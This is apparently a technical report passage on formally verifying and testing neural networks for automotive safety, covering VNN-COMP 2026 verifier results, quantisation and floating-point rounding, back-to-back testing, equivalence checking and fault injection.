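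The leading tools now use branch and bound with a fast relaxation:

1. The tool computes a lower bound for the whole problem and searches for a counterexample.
2. If neither settles the property, it splits an undecided neuron, or the range of one input, into two cases.
3. It computes a new bound for each case and discards the cases in which the property holds.
4. It repeats this with the remaining cases until none are left, it finds a counterexample or time runs out.

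Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, so a GPU can process many cases at once. The choice of which neuron to split matters because one split may determine the states of several others. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes VeriStable, a tool built around this effect. Compared with five other verifiers, VeriStable ranked first or tied for first on five of six problem sets.

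Verifying the inference code directly is much harder than verifying the trained model. When Manino and colleagues ran software verifiers on code for whole networks, the tools solved fewer than 10% of the problems, and networks with 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what they could handle. Engineers who want a proof for a larger network have to start from the trained model and show separately that the code matches it.

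### The 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best guide to what verifiers can do. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, up from seven in 2025. The main part had 24 sets of problems with 3,373 properties, and a smaller part had another 245. Each team chose from rented computers of equal cost, most of them with one GPU. In the main part, the time limit for each problem ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

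The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or 94%. Its results on some of the networks were:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% |
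| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Lattice networks, a specially structured type | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Almost a third of the problems in the overall share concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the rest. But several image benchmarks leave out the properties that plain CROWN can prove, which lowers the shares for those networks.

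In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main part, or 95%, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The main part now includes harder networks that used to be in the smaller part, so the slightly lower share in 2026 doesn't mean the tools got worse. From 2025 to 2026, the share rose from 64.5% to 80.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.7% to 91.7% on the simplified YOLO object detector. It stayed about the same for the transformers (62.5% and 61.5%). Many sets contain randomly drawn problems, so small differences between years mean little.

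Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second and settled 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Its two developers wrote it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Building a competitive verifier used to take a research group years, so a lack of tools is becoming less of an obstacle for companies.

The competition may make verification look easier than it is for an engineer at a car maker, because developers know the types of problem in advance and can tune their tools. König and colleagues tested verifiers on 79 image classifiers with little tuning, much as a practitioner would. The experiments took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. No tool was best on every problem, and most supported only ReLU networks. Even in 2026, Vibecheck found a counterexample in about four seconds for one robustness problem that α,β-CROWN could not settle. Running several verifiers in parallel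 is therefore probably better than relying on the competition's winner.

### Wrong answers

These tools are sound in principle, but eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong answer on the main problems in 2026. Agate gave 955 wrong answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one. These counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. An invalid counterexample does little harm, because engineers can run the network on it and see that the property holds there. A false proof is more dangerous because it could enter a safety argument unnoticed.

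The organisers usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and the runner-up for 123. The benchmark's developers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other networks, so its 200 reported proofs need an independent check.

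Problems with known answers provide a better test. In one set, whose developers made the counterexamples hard to find, α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) used networks whose robustness could be calculated in advance, and found a programming bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

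Rounding complicates the definition of a wrong answer. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one computer but not on another. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly. If its output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to reject another tool's proof. The issue also affects cars, because *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) found that leading verifiers did not cover everything a deployed network can compute.

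In the longer term, the competition aims for verifiers to output each proof in a form that a second program can check. This would also help car makers, because Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires confidence in tools whose errors could go unnoticed. That confidence would be easier to establish for a small proof checker than for a verifier with thousands of lines of GPU code.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

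The number of inputs often matters more than the number of parameters. With two inputs, a verifier can cut each input's range into 100 parts and check 10,000 small regions, however large the network is. This helps explain why tools can handle lattice networks with 67 million parameters. With 3,072 inputs, cutting each range in half would give 2³⁰⁷² regions, so the tools split neurons instead.

The size of the input region determines how many neurons are undecided. In a small enough region, such as the one around x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2 in the example network, every neuron is decided and the verifier needs no split. This also makes large networks easy to verify for tiny changes. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. On networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and found six counterexamples.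 The proofs are correct, but they cover movements far smaller than the vibration of a camera on a car.

Two networks can even compute the same function and differ in difficulty. In the example, the first neuron is always active because x1 + x2 is never negative. But any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so setting t = x1 + x2 − 1 gives

y = 1 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

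The outputs are the same as before, but the network now has three undecided neurons instead of one. A 2026 benchmark made networks harder to verify in a similar way, by turning decided neurons into undecided ones. With three times the original time limit, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 problems in that set, and PyRAT settled 78%. Training matters for the same reason, since certified training produces networks with tighter bounds and ordinary training does nothing to keep neurons decided.

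The activation function, which is applied after each weighted sum, also affects what a tool can verify. ReLU has two straight pieces, so the bounds are exact after enough splits. The sigmoid function is an S-shaped curve, so splitting its range tightens the bounds but never makes them exact, and a tool may fail to prove a property that holds with no margin.

The drone controller shows that the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. It has only 275 parameters, but the task is to prove that it keeps the drone stable over a range of positions and speeds. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80 problems, while no other tool proved any.

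### Camera networks and transformers

Many object detectors need no more than 138 million parameters. The larger gap is in image size. A full HD colour image has about 6.2 million values (1,920 × 1,080 × 3), which is 41 times as many as VGG-16 receives and 767 times as many as the simplified YOLO detector in the competition receives. The VGG-16 problems also range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, so the 18 proofs don't mean that tools can verify any property of a network that size.

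The largest inputs in the 2026 competition were in a benchmark from the aerospace company Collins, with 1.2 million input values and 1.8 million parameters. Each input is about the size of a 640 × 640 colour image, which is common for object detectors. Four tools found counterexamples for all six of the benchmark's properties, and none proved that any property held. Verifiers can therefore find faults at this scale, but it remains unclear how often they could prove the absence of faults.

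Transformers, which many newer perception networks use, add another difficulty. In an ordinary layer, the weights are fixed, so each sum is a linear function of the layer's inputs. A transformer's self-attention computes how relevant one part of the image is to another by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the image. If both equal a number a between −1 and 1, their product a² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives [−1, 1]. Splitting the range into cases tightens the bounds, but no finite number of cases makes the product linear. Self-attention then applies softmax, which adds exponentials and a division.

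The two transformers in the competition were much simpler than those in use. They had two and three layers and classified about 60% of the small pictures in CIFAR-10 correctly. Their developers had replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers once training ends. The properties to be verified allowed each colour value to change by only one step out of 255. Even so, α,β-CROWN settled 123 of the 200 problems within 100 seconds each.

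### Verifying a controller together with the car

For a controller, verifying how the car moves is often more useful than verifying a single output. Closed-loop verification does this by analysing the network together with equations for the vehicle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly comparison of four tools on 12 such systems.

One is an adaptive cruise control with five layers of 20 neurons. The network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and their relative speed. It outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. In the test scenario, the car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away and suddenly brakes at about 2 m/s². The required distance is

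10 + 1.4·v metres,

where v is the car's own speed in metres per second. At the initial speed of about 30 m/s, this is roughly 52 metres. The tools have to show that the car keeps this distance for 5 seconds. In outline, they proceed as follows:

1. They represent all permitted starting positions and speeds as a set.
2. They compute a set that contains every command the network could give.
3. They use the vehicle equations to compute where both cars could be 0.1 seconds later.
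4. They repeat this 50 times and check the distance throughout.

A successful proof covers every starting point in the set and directly concerns the hazard. However, small errors can accumulate because each step starts from a set that is already slightly too large. The proof also depends on how accurate the model of the car is. In this benchmark, the network receives the exact distance instead of a radar measurement, and the car in front brakes in only one way. Some tools simplify the problem further. For example, immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously rather than every 0.1 seconds, so its result applies to a slightly different controller.

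A proof can also cover unlimited time. Engineers define a set of safe states and prove that a system in that set will still be in it after the next step, so a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The 2026 VNN-COMP included 12 problems of this kind for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all of them. The controllers in both competitions were small. Sasaki and colleagues note that such methods are still hard to apply to very large networks.

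### Ways around the size limit

The simplest response is to verify only small networks. This suits functions such as cruise control, fuel injection and battery monitoring, which have few inputs and don't need millions of parameters. Size is no longer a good reason to dismiss formal verification for these functions.

Engineers can also try to make a large network smaller. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) presents a tool, R4V, that changes a network's architecture so that verifiers can handle it or check it faster. Its case studies include DAVE-2, which steers a car from camera images, and DroNet, which steers a drone. But the proof applies only to the new network, so the team has to put that network in the car and show that it still drives well enough.

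Decomposition splits the proof into parts without changing the network. Engineers prove that the first part's outputs always satisfy some condition, then prove that the second part is safe whenever the condition holds. In the example network, the first layer's outputs are h1 and h2. Separate ranges for h1 and h2 are not enough, because they allow y = h1 − h2 to be −1. The condition h1 ≥ h2 is enough, and it holds because x1 + x2 is never less than x1 − x2. For a large network, engineers have to find a condition that is strong enough to prove the second part safe but still provable for the first, and this can be as hard as the original problem.

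Another option is to verify only the last layers, as the competition did for its sentence classifiers. A large language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the developers reduce to 30, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the result. The developers rewrote each sentence in several ways without changing its meaning, and took the smallest box that contained all the lists. Verifiers then checked whether the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

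The proof applies only inside the box, and another harmless rewording might fall outside it. A counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any sentence. Similarly, if the early layers of a pedestrian detector failed to respond to a person in dark clothing, a proof about its last layers would not reveal the failure.

Finally, engineers can accept a probabilistic guarantee. The verifier NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction. In the simplest form of this method, engineers run the network on 999 random inputs and record the largest error. The error on another input from the same source will exceed this value with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, averaged over repetitions of the whole experiment. The size of the network hardly matters, because the method only requires running the network.

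The guarantee depends on where future inputs come from. In the faulty example network, only 0.5% of the square violates the requirement, so a statement that 99% of random inputs are safe would be true. But if the car spends several minutes with x2 close to 0, the network could be wrong for most of that time.

The 2025 competition shows that treating probabilistic guarantees as proofs can be misleading. NNV declared 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties true, probably by its conformal method, since it found far fewer proofs for smaller networks. α,β-CROWN produced counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and optimisation, declared 795 of the 1,080 sentence properties true. There were counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080, so at least 362 of its answers were wrong. A probabilistic guarantee can support a requirement that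 permits a certain error rate, but under Table 7 a team should count it as testing, not formal verification.

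## Does a result about the trained model hold for the deployed code? Back-to-back testing

A formal verifier analyzes the function defined by a file of weights. The car runs inference code that engineers derived from that file, and the numbers in the code often differ from those in the file. The back-to-back test in Table 7 runs the model and the code on the same inputs and checks whether their outputs match. A team needs this kind of evidence to apply results about the model to the code.

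A neural network for a car now usually goes through several tools after training, and each tool produces a new version that back-to-back testing can compare. Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 conclusion that the method does not apply to learned components therefore no longer holds. ISO/IEC (2020) includes back-to-back testing in its guidelines for AI-based systems, and defines it as using another version of the system as a "pseudo-oracle" that supplies the expected results. The prefix "pseudo" is there because the other version can also be wrong.

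### From the trained model to the running code

A typical sequence of steps looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Export | A converter writes the network in an exchange format, often ONNX | An operation that no longer does the same thing |
| Optimisation | A tool merges operations and computes constants in advance | Different rounding, or a wrong simplification |
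| Quantisation | A tool replaces floating-point numbers with small integers | Rounding, and cutting off values outside the permitted range |
| Compilation | A compiler generates instructions for the target processor | A different order of arithmetic, lower precision, or a compiler bug |
| Execution | The code runs with the car's own libraries and camera | Inputs scaled differently, or a library routine that rounds differently |

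Even the file that a verifier reads may not contain the original network. In MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a script folds the input and output scaling of a collision avoidance network into its first and last layers, then exports the result to a new ONNX file, which α,β-CROWN verifies.

Optimisers make similar changes to save time. For example, they can replace (x/255)·w with x·(w/255), because w/255 is a constant that they can compute once. The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every operation, so the results can differ in their last digits.

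The precision of the numbers also matters. At x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.6, the second neuron of the example network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) is inactive, so y is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Suppose y is a distance and the car brakes when it is below 0.9. A bug-free program that uses 32-bit numbers computes about 0.90000004 and does not brake, while a bug-free program that uses 64-bit numbers computes 0.8999999999999999 and brakes.

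*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) distinguishes between the functions that the same weights define in ideal real-number arithmetic, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and k-bit fixed-point arithmetic. A proof about one of these functions does not automatically hold for the others.

### Rounding to multiples of 1/15

Quantisation usually changes the numbers much more than the other steps. A common scheme turns a value v into an integer q, and back into an approximate value v̂:

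q = clamp(round(v/s) + z, lowest, highest), v̂ = s·(q − z)

Here s is the step size, z is an offset, and "clamp" replaces anything outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. Take the example network with 4-bit inputs, s = 1/15 and z = 0, so that q runs from 0 to 15. The input 0.6 becomes exactly 9. But 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, which is halfway between two integers:

| Rule for halves | 0.3 becomes | y | Does the car brake below 0.9? |
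|---|---|---|---|
| Round to the even neighbour | 4/15 | 13/15 ≈ 0.867 | Yes |
| Round away from zero | 5/15 | 14/15 ≈ 0.933 | No |

Python rounds halves to the even neighbour, while C's standard "round" function rounds them away from zero, so a Python model and its C code can easily disagree on halves. Using the same rule may not be enough to make them agree. A program that stores 0.3 as a 32-bit number and multiplies it by 15 in 64 bits gets about 4.50000018, which rounds to 5 under both rules.

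Clamping can cause larger errors. The first neuron's output can reach 2, or 30 steps of 1/15. If the code also stored that output in 4 bits with the same step size, it would clamp the output to 1 and compute y = 1 instead of 2 at x1 = x2 = 1. Engineers often choose each layer's range from a sample of inputs, so the code may clamp values that occur only in unusual scenes.

### How large a difference to accept

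Engineers can often calculate a tolerance from the arithmetic. Rounding to multiples of 1/15 changes each input by at most 1/30. In the example network, y is either x1 + x2 or 2·x2, so it changes by at most 2/30 = 1/15. If the code's output differs from the model's by more than that, input rounding alone cannot explain the difference.

A tolerance of 1/15 can still hide a fault. If the converter changed the first neuron's weight on x1 from 1 to 14/15, the code would output −1/15 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. This violates the requirement y ≥ 0 but stays within the tolerance. A separate test with inputs that are multiples of 1/15 would catch the fault, because those inputs need no rounding and the tolerance can therefore be practically zero.

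There are only 16 × 16 = 256 such inputs, so engineers can run all of them and prove that the quantised code satisfies y ≥ 0. Exhaustive testing also works for somewhat larger functions. For example, five 8-bit inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which a computer could check in 13 days at a million per second. A camera image has far too many possible combinations of pixel values to check them all.

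A numerical tolerance is the wrong measure for a decision, because a tiny difference near a threshold can change the decision, while a large one far from it may not matter. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, the original example network and the one with 4-bit inputs disagree about braking for about 1.7% of them. An engineer who compared only overall accuracy could miss this, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of images can disagree on as many as 10% if they fail on different images. Teams should count disagreements input by input and examine each one that affects safety.

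### Which inputs to use

Recorded drives show how the code behaves in ordinary conditions, but they may contain few of the inputs where conversion errors matter most. A tester should add inputs near decision thresholds and inputs that bring layer values close to their limits. Values exactly halfway between two rounding steps need their own tests, because random real numbers almost never land on them. A sensor that reports in tenths often does. With steps of 1/15, five of its eleven possible readings from 0 to 1 are halfway values (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9).

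If testers feed the trained model and the deployed code an image that has already been scaled, they can't detect that the car's software scales images differently. The reference should also be the original network in the software that trained it, because a test that uses the exported file as its reference can't detect errors introduced by the export.

Part 6 already requires a test environment as close as possible to the target environment and an analysis of any differences. Salay and Czarnecki consider this requirement even more important for learned components, partly because training can fit a network to details of the training environment.

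Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCerDCL* that if two versions disagree on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will miss every disagreement 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 random inputs with no disagreements. ProCerDCL keeps drawing inputs until it has enough evidence to accept or reject a stated limit on that rate, or stops without a decision.

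Li and colleagues applied it to networks compiled with TorchInductor and TensorRT, two widely used deep learning compilers. With a limit of 0.1%, they accepted 817 of 840 combinations of input and compiler, rejected 4 and reached no conclusion on 19. This is encouraging, but each verdict covers only small random changes around one chosen input. To estimate how often the versions would disagree on the road, engineers would have to sample real driving data.

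### What agreement leaves open

Both versions can be wrong in the same way. If training left a weight of 1.02 in the example network, the model and a faithful 32-bit program would both give −0.02 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the test would pass. Similarly, a detector that never learned to recognise wheelchair users will miss them both before and after conversion.

When the model and the deployed code give different outputs, the fault may be in the model. Suppose the converter also rounds the weights to multiples of 1/15. Since 1.02 × 15 = 15.3, the faulty weight becomes 15/15 = 1, so quantisation happens to correct it. The test then shows a difference of 0.02, and an engineer who assumed that the model was correct would look for the fault in the code.

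Back-to-back testing checks whether the deployed code behaves like the trained model, which requirements-based tests and proofs usually don't check. It needs no labels, so a team can run it on every frame it has recorded. The team still needs requirements-based tests or a proof to show that the model itself is correct.

### Bugs in converters and compilers

Conversion errors are common enough to justify back-to-back testing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examines 200 failures in two tools that convert networks to ONNX, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow. In 56% of cases the converter crashed, which a developer is unlikely to miss. In 65 cases (33%) it produced a wrong model. Most failures (148 of 200) arose when the converter translated individual operations. In the TensorFlow converter, many of the algorithmic errors came from optimisations,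 such as one that reshaped an array incorrectly.

These figures cover only failures that people noticed, so they don't show how often a conversion goes wrong. Crashes are easier to notice than wrong results, so the true share of wrong models may well be higher than a third.

Compilers have similar problems. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) presents a tool that generates networks to trigger a compiler's optimisations. The tool found 42 confirmed bugs, 20 of them in the optimisation logic. Six of the 42 led to inconsistent results, and such bugs can occur without an error message. Every static analysis in Table 7 could miss them when run on a team's own source code, because the fault is in the compiler. Comparing outputs on the target processor might find them.

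### Why a proof over real numbers can fail in a computer

The example network shows how rounding can undermine a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Add a million inside the first neuron and subtract it again at the end:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1,000,000) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1,000,000

In exact arithmetic, this is the same function as before, so y ≥ 0 still holds and a verifier can prove it. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 1/16 apart. At x1 = 0.03 and x2 = 0, the first neuron should output 1,000,000.03, which the computer rounds to 1,000,000. The second neuron outputs 0.03. What happens next depends on the order of the two subtractions:

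- if the code subtracts the million first, it gets 0 − 0.03 = −0.03, which violates the requirement;
- if it subtracts 0.03 first, the result rounds back to 1,000,000, and y is 0.

A compiler that reorders the sum to save time can therefore decide whether the proved property holds.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to attack real verification results. They changed the brightness of an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that the network's answer was robust. Then they searched the region covered by the proof for an image that the running network classified differently. They ran a separate search for each of five PyTorch implementations of the same operation, two for CPUs and three for GPUs, because the implementations round differently.

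That attack started from artificial images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations around unaltered test images. Researchers later examined whether any verifier covers the network that a device runs.

*No Soundness in the Real World* answers this with networks that contain a hidden switch. One switch computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the 32-bit format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Other switches depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. One such network, running in PyTorch on a GPU, classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed one at a time. All ten verifier configurations tested in the paper, including several based on CROWN, missed the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches.

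Nobody would build such a network by accident, so the result matters most to a car maker that buys a trained network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust. But the effect of batch size is relevant to everyone. Test teams tend to process images in large batches because it is faster, while a car usually processes each frame as it arrives, so a back-to-back test should use the same batch size as the car.

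### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the practical risk. The certification method it examines uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input changes. If the winning class leads every other class by more than L·ε, no input change of size ε or less can alter the answer. This check is cautious, so one might expect it to absorb rounding errors.

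A result about the trained model does not always hold for the deployed code. For three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found images that the check wrongly declared robust, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. With 16-bit numbers, the corresponding changes were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. For changes of the size researchers normally study (0.141 to 0.3), a search around the test images found no false result for any of the three networks.

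Murray then added large constants to the last hidden layer and cancelled them in the output layer, like the million in the example above. The handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the check still classed 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust. At least 24 of those results were false. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, at least 370 of the robust results, or 7.9%, were false.

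So the danger comes mainly from large intermediate values and low precision. Engineers can check for both without a new verifier by recording the largest values in each layer and comparing the code with a 64-bit run of the same network.

The proof can also include rounding. Murray's new check requires the margin to exceed L·ε plus an upper bound on how much rounding can change it. It also rules out numbers too large for the format. On four of five image classifiers, it kept at least 98.3% of the correct answers that the original check certified, and on CIFAR-10 it kept 76.6%. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. An older tool that also accounts for rounding lost most of its results on three of the five networks.

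The new check handles only fully connected networks, assumes standard rounding, and certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers. According to Murray, most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, still assume exact arithmetic throughout. Some tools, such as PyRAT, guard against rounding errors in their own calculations, but their proofs still apply to the ideal network and don't cover rounding in the car.

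In the verification competition, Ladner and colleagues run each counterexample in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which makes the verdicts reproducible. They concede that for an input extremely close to the boundary of a property, the verdict depends on the implementation.

### Proving that two networks agree

Equivalence checking replaces the sample of inputs in a back-to-back test with a proof about every input in a region. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, describe two versions of the question for networks f₁ and f₂:

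- ε-equivalence means that ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every input x in the region;
- Top-1 equivalence means that both networks choose the same class for every input in the region.

If a verifier has proved y ≥ c for the model, and the code's output never differs from the model's by more than ε, the code satisfies y ≥ c − ε. To get y ≥ 0 for the code, engineers should therefore prove y ≥ ε for the model. The example network can't meet this stronger requirement, because its output is exactly 0 wherever x2 is 0. For a battery estimate that provably stays within 5 percentage points of the true charge, a conversion error of up to 0.5 points would widen the limit to 5.5.

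Subtracting the output range of one network from that of the other gives only a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. The correct example network has outputs between 0 and 2, and the one with the weight of 1.02 has outputs between −0.02 and about 1.98. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the difference lies between about −2 and 2.

Differential verification tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. The first neurons of the two example networks are identical, so their difference is 0. The sums in the second neurons differ by 0.02·x1, which lies between 0 and 0.02. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs of the second neurons also differ by at most 0.02. The output neuron subtracts the second neuron's output, so the faulty network's output is between 0 and 0.02 below the correct one. This bound is exact, and computing it didn't require splitting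 into cases.

Both questions are as hard in the worst case as ordinary verification (coNP-complete), but following the difference saves a lot of work when the weights are similar. Teuber and colleagues compared their tool, VeryDiff, with α,β-CROWN on networks and smaller "pruned" versions of them, from which developers had removed connections:

| Networks | Property | Proofs, VeryDiff | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, VeryDiff | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN |
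|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | ε-equivalence | 150 | 121 | 153 | 150 |
| Handwritten digits | ε-equivalence | 352 | 175 | 62 | 110 |
| Particle physics | Same class when the original is confident | 77 | 18 | – | – |

α,β-CROWN remained better at finding counterexamples for the digit networks, so it makes sense to run both. For plain Top-1 equivalence, following the difference did not help at all. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose the weaker property in the last row, which requires the same class only where the original network's confidence is above a chosen level. This can hold over much larger regions, but it depends on the original network being uncertain when it should be. A detector that confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a statue would cause trouble here too.

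Pruning leaves the numbers in floating point, so checking a quantised network also requires a model of rounding and clamping. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) provides one based on zonotopes, the sets that abstract interpretation uses to track unknowns shared between values. Within the permitted range, rounding moves a value by at most half a step, so the method adds an unknown error between −½ and ½. Near the limits, it uses a sloping band that covers both rounding and clamping.

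For the two smallest input regions of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, a version with extra constraints gave error bounds 70 to 85% narrower than an earlier tool's and took 65 to 80% less time. For larger regions, the earlier tool's bounds were narrower. A version without the constraints was almost 300 times faster on average and still gave useful bounds.

Results for such small networks are relevant to a battery monitor or an engine controller, but camera networks are much larger. The analysis and the deployed code must also use the same rounding rule. Debbas and colleagues round halves to the nearest even integer, so their analysis turns 4.5 into 4. If the car's code turns it into 5, the proof does not apply to that code.

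Such checks may soon become easier to set up. The competition's standard language for properties could describe only one network at a time until version 2.0, released in 2026, added properties that relate several networks. PyRAT already supports such properties.

### Code with an exact specification

A team can avoid much of this work by specifying the arithmetic exactly before anyone writes or generates code. For a quantised network, the specification would fix the step size of every layer, the rule for halves, the limits for clamping and the number of bits for intermediate totals. The 4-bit example network then becomes

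y = (max(0, k1 + k2) − max(0, k1 − k2)) / 15,

where k1 and k2 are integers from 0 to 15. Everything before the final division is exact.

Integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers can be as large as 16,384, so adding just two products can exceed 32,767, the largest signed 16-bit number. A signed 32-bit total has room for more than 100,000 such products.

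With such a specification, the tolerance in a back-to-back test is zero, so every difference is a bug and nobody has to decide whether 0.02 is acceptable. A verifier can also analyse the same integer function that the car computes. Jia and Rinard recommended quantised networks as one solution for this reason, and *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to proofs that hold in deployment.

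Floating-point code can be specified exactly too, but the specification also has to fix the order of every sum. According to the same paper, interval bounds are valid for the deployed code if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules, and the order never changes. GPU libraries make this difficult because they may choose a different routine for a different batch size or processor.

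A qualified code generator, like the one in the helicopter weight estimator, gives engineers a reason to trust the translation without checking every output. That trust covers only the steps the generator performs. If it produces C code, engineers still have to compile it, and a compiler setting that allows operations to be reordered for speed can change the results again. Quantisation often happens before the generator runs, so the generator can correctly translate a network that has already lost too much precision.

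For these reasons, Ansys' argument that qualified tools make the back-to-back test unnecessary is less convincing for a neural network than for ordinary control code. It could hold if the qualification covers every step from the trained weights to the processor's instructions. If it doesn't, running the recorded test inputs on the target processor checks all these steps at once, with less effort than qualifying each of them.

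## What does fault injection show about a network?

For the fault injection test in Table 7, engineers deliberately corrupt variables, code or processor registers and observe what the unit does.

With a neural network, engineers can use the method for three purposes:

- flipping bits in weights, intermediate results or registers shows what a hardware fault could do;
- corrupting the inputs shows how the network reacts to a broken sensor;
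- changing the weights, the training data or the training program produces a faulty network on purpose, which shows whether a team's tests would notice such a fault.

Salay and colleagues considered fault injection usable without changes. They point out that a random change to a neuron's connections in a running network is really an ordinary fault in the underlying software, not a machine learning fault. Faults in the training set or the learning algorithm are specific to machine learning. A bit-flip test and a test with a badly trained network therefore measure the effects of different kinds of faults, even when both start by changing a weight.

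### One flipped bit in the example network

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its size, and 23 bits for its digits. All six weights of the example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), are 1 or −1. One flipped bit changes a weight of 1 as follows:

| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −1 |
| Highest exponent bit | Infinity |
| Any other exponent bit | Between 2⁻⁶⁴ (practically 0) and 0.5 |
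| Highest digit bit | 1.5 |
| Lowest digit bit | About 1.0000001 |

If the highest exponent bit flips in the first neuron's weight on x1, y is infinite whenever x1 is above 0. The correct output never exceeds 2, so a range check catches the error.

If the sign of x2's weight in the first neuron flips, both neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2), and y is 0 for every input. This satisfies y ≥ 0, so the error goes undetected. If y were the distance to an obstacle, the car would brake unnecessarily. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a hardware fault makes the output wrong without raising an error.

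Even an infinite weight can go unnoticed. If the highest exponent bit of the second neuron's weight on x2 flips, the weight becomes minus infinity. For any x2 above 0, the neuron's sum is then also minus infinity, and ReLU turns it into 0. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25, the network returns 0.75 instead of 0.5.

The network has 6 × 32 = 192 possible single-bit flips in its weights. In the repaired C code, five of them make the output infinite for some inputs, and 62 make it negative but finite. The other 125 change the function without ever violating y ≥ 0. Checking only that requirement would therefore miss almost two thirds of the faults, although many of them change y very little.

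Storing weights as integers limits the damage a bit flip can do. Suppose the code stores each weight as a signed 8-bit integer in steps of 1/64, so that 1 becomes 64. A single flip can then change a weight by at most 128 steps, or 2, and cannot make it infinite. But flipping the highest bit turns 64 into −64, a weight of −1. This is the same sign error as before, so y is again 0 for every input.

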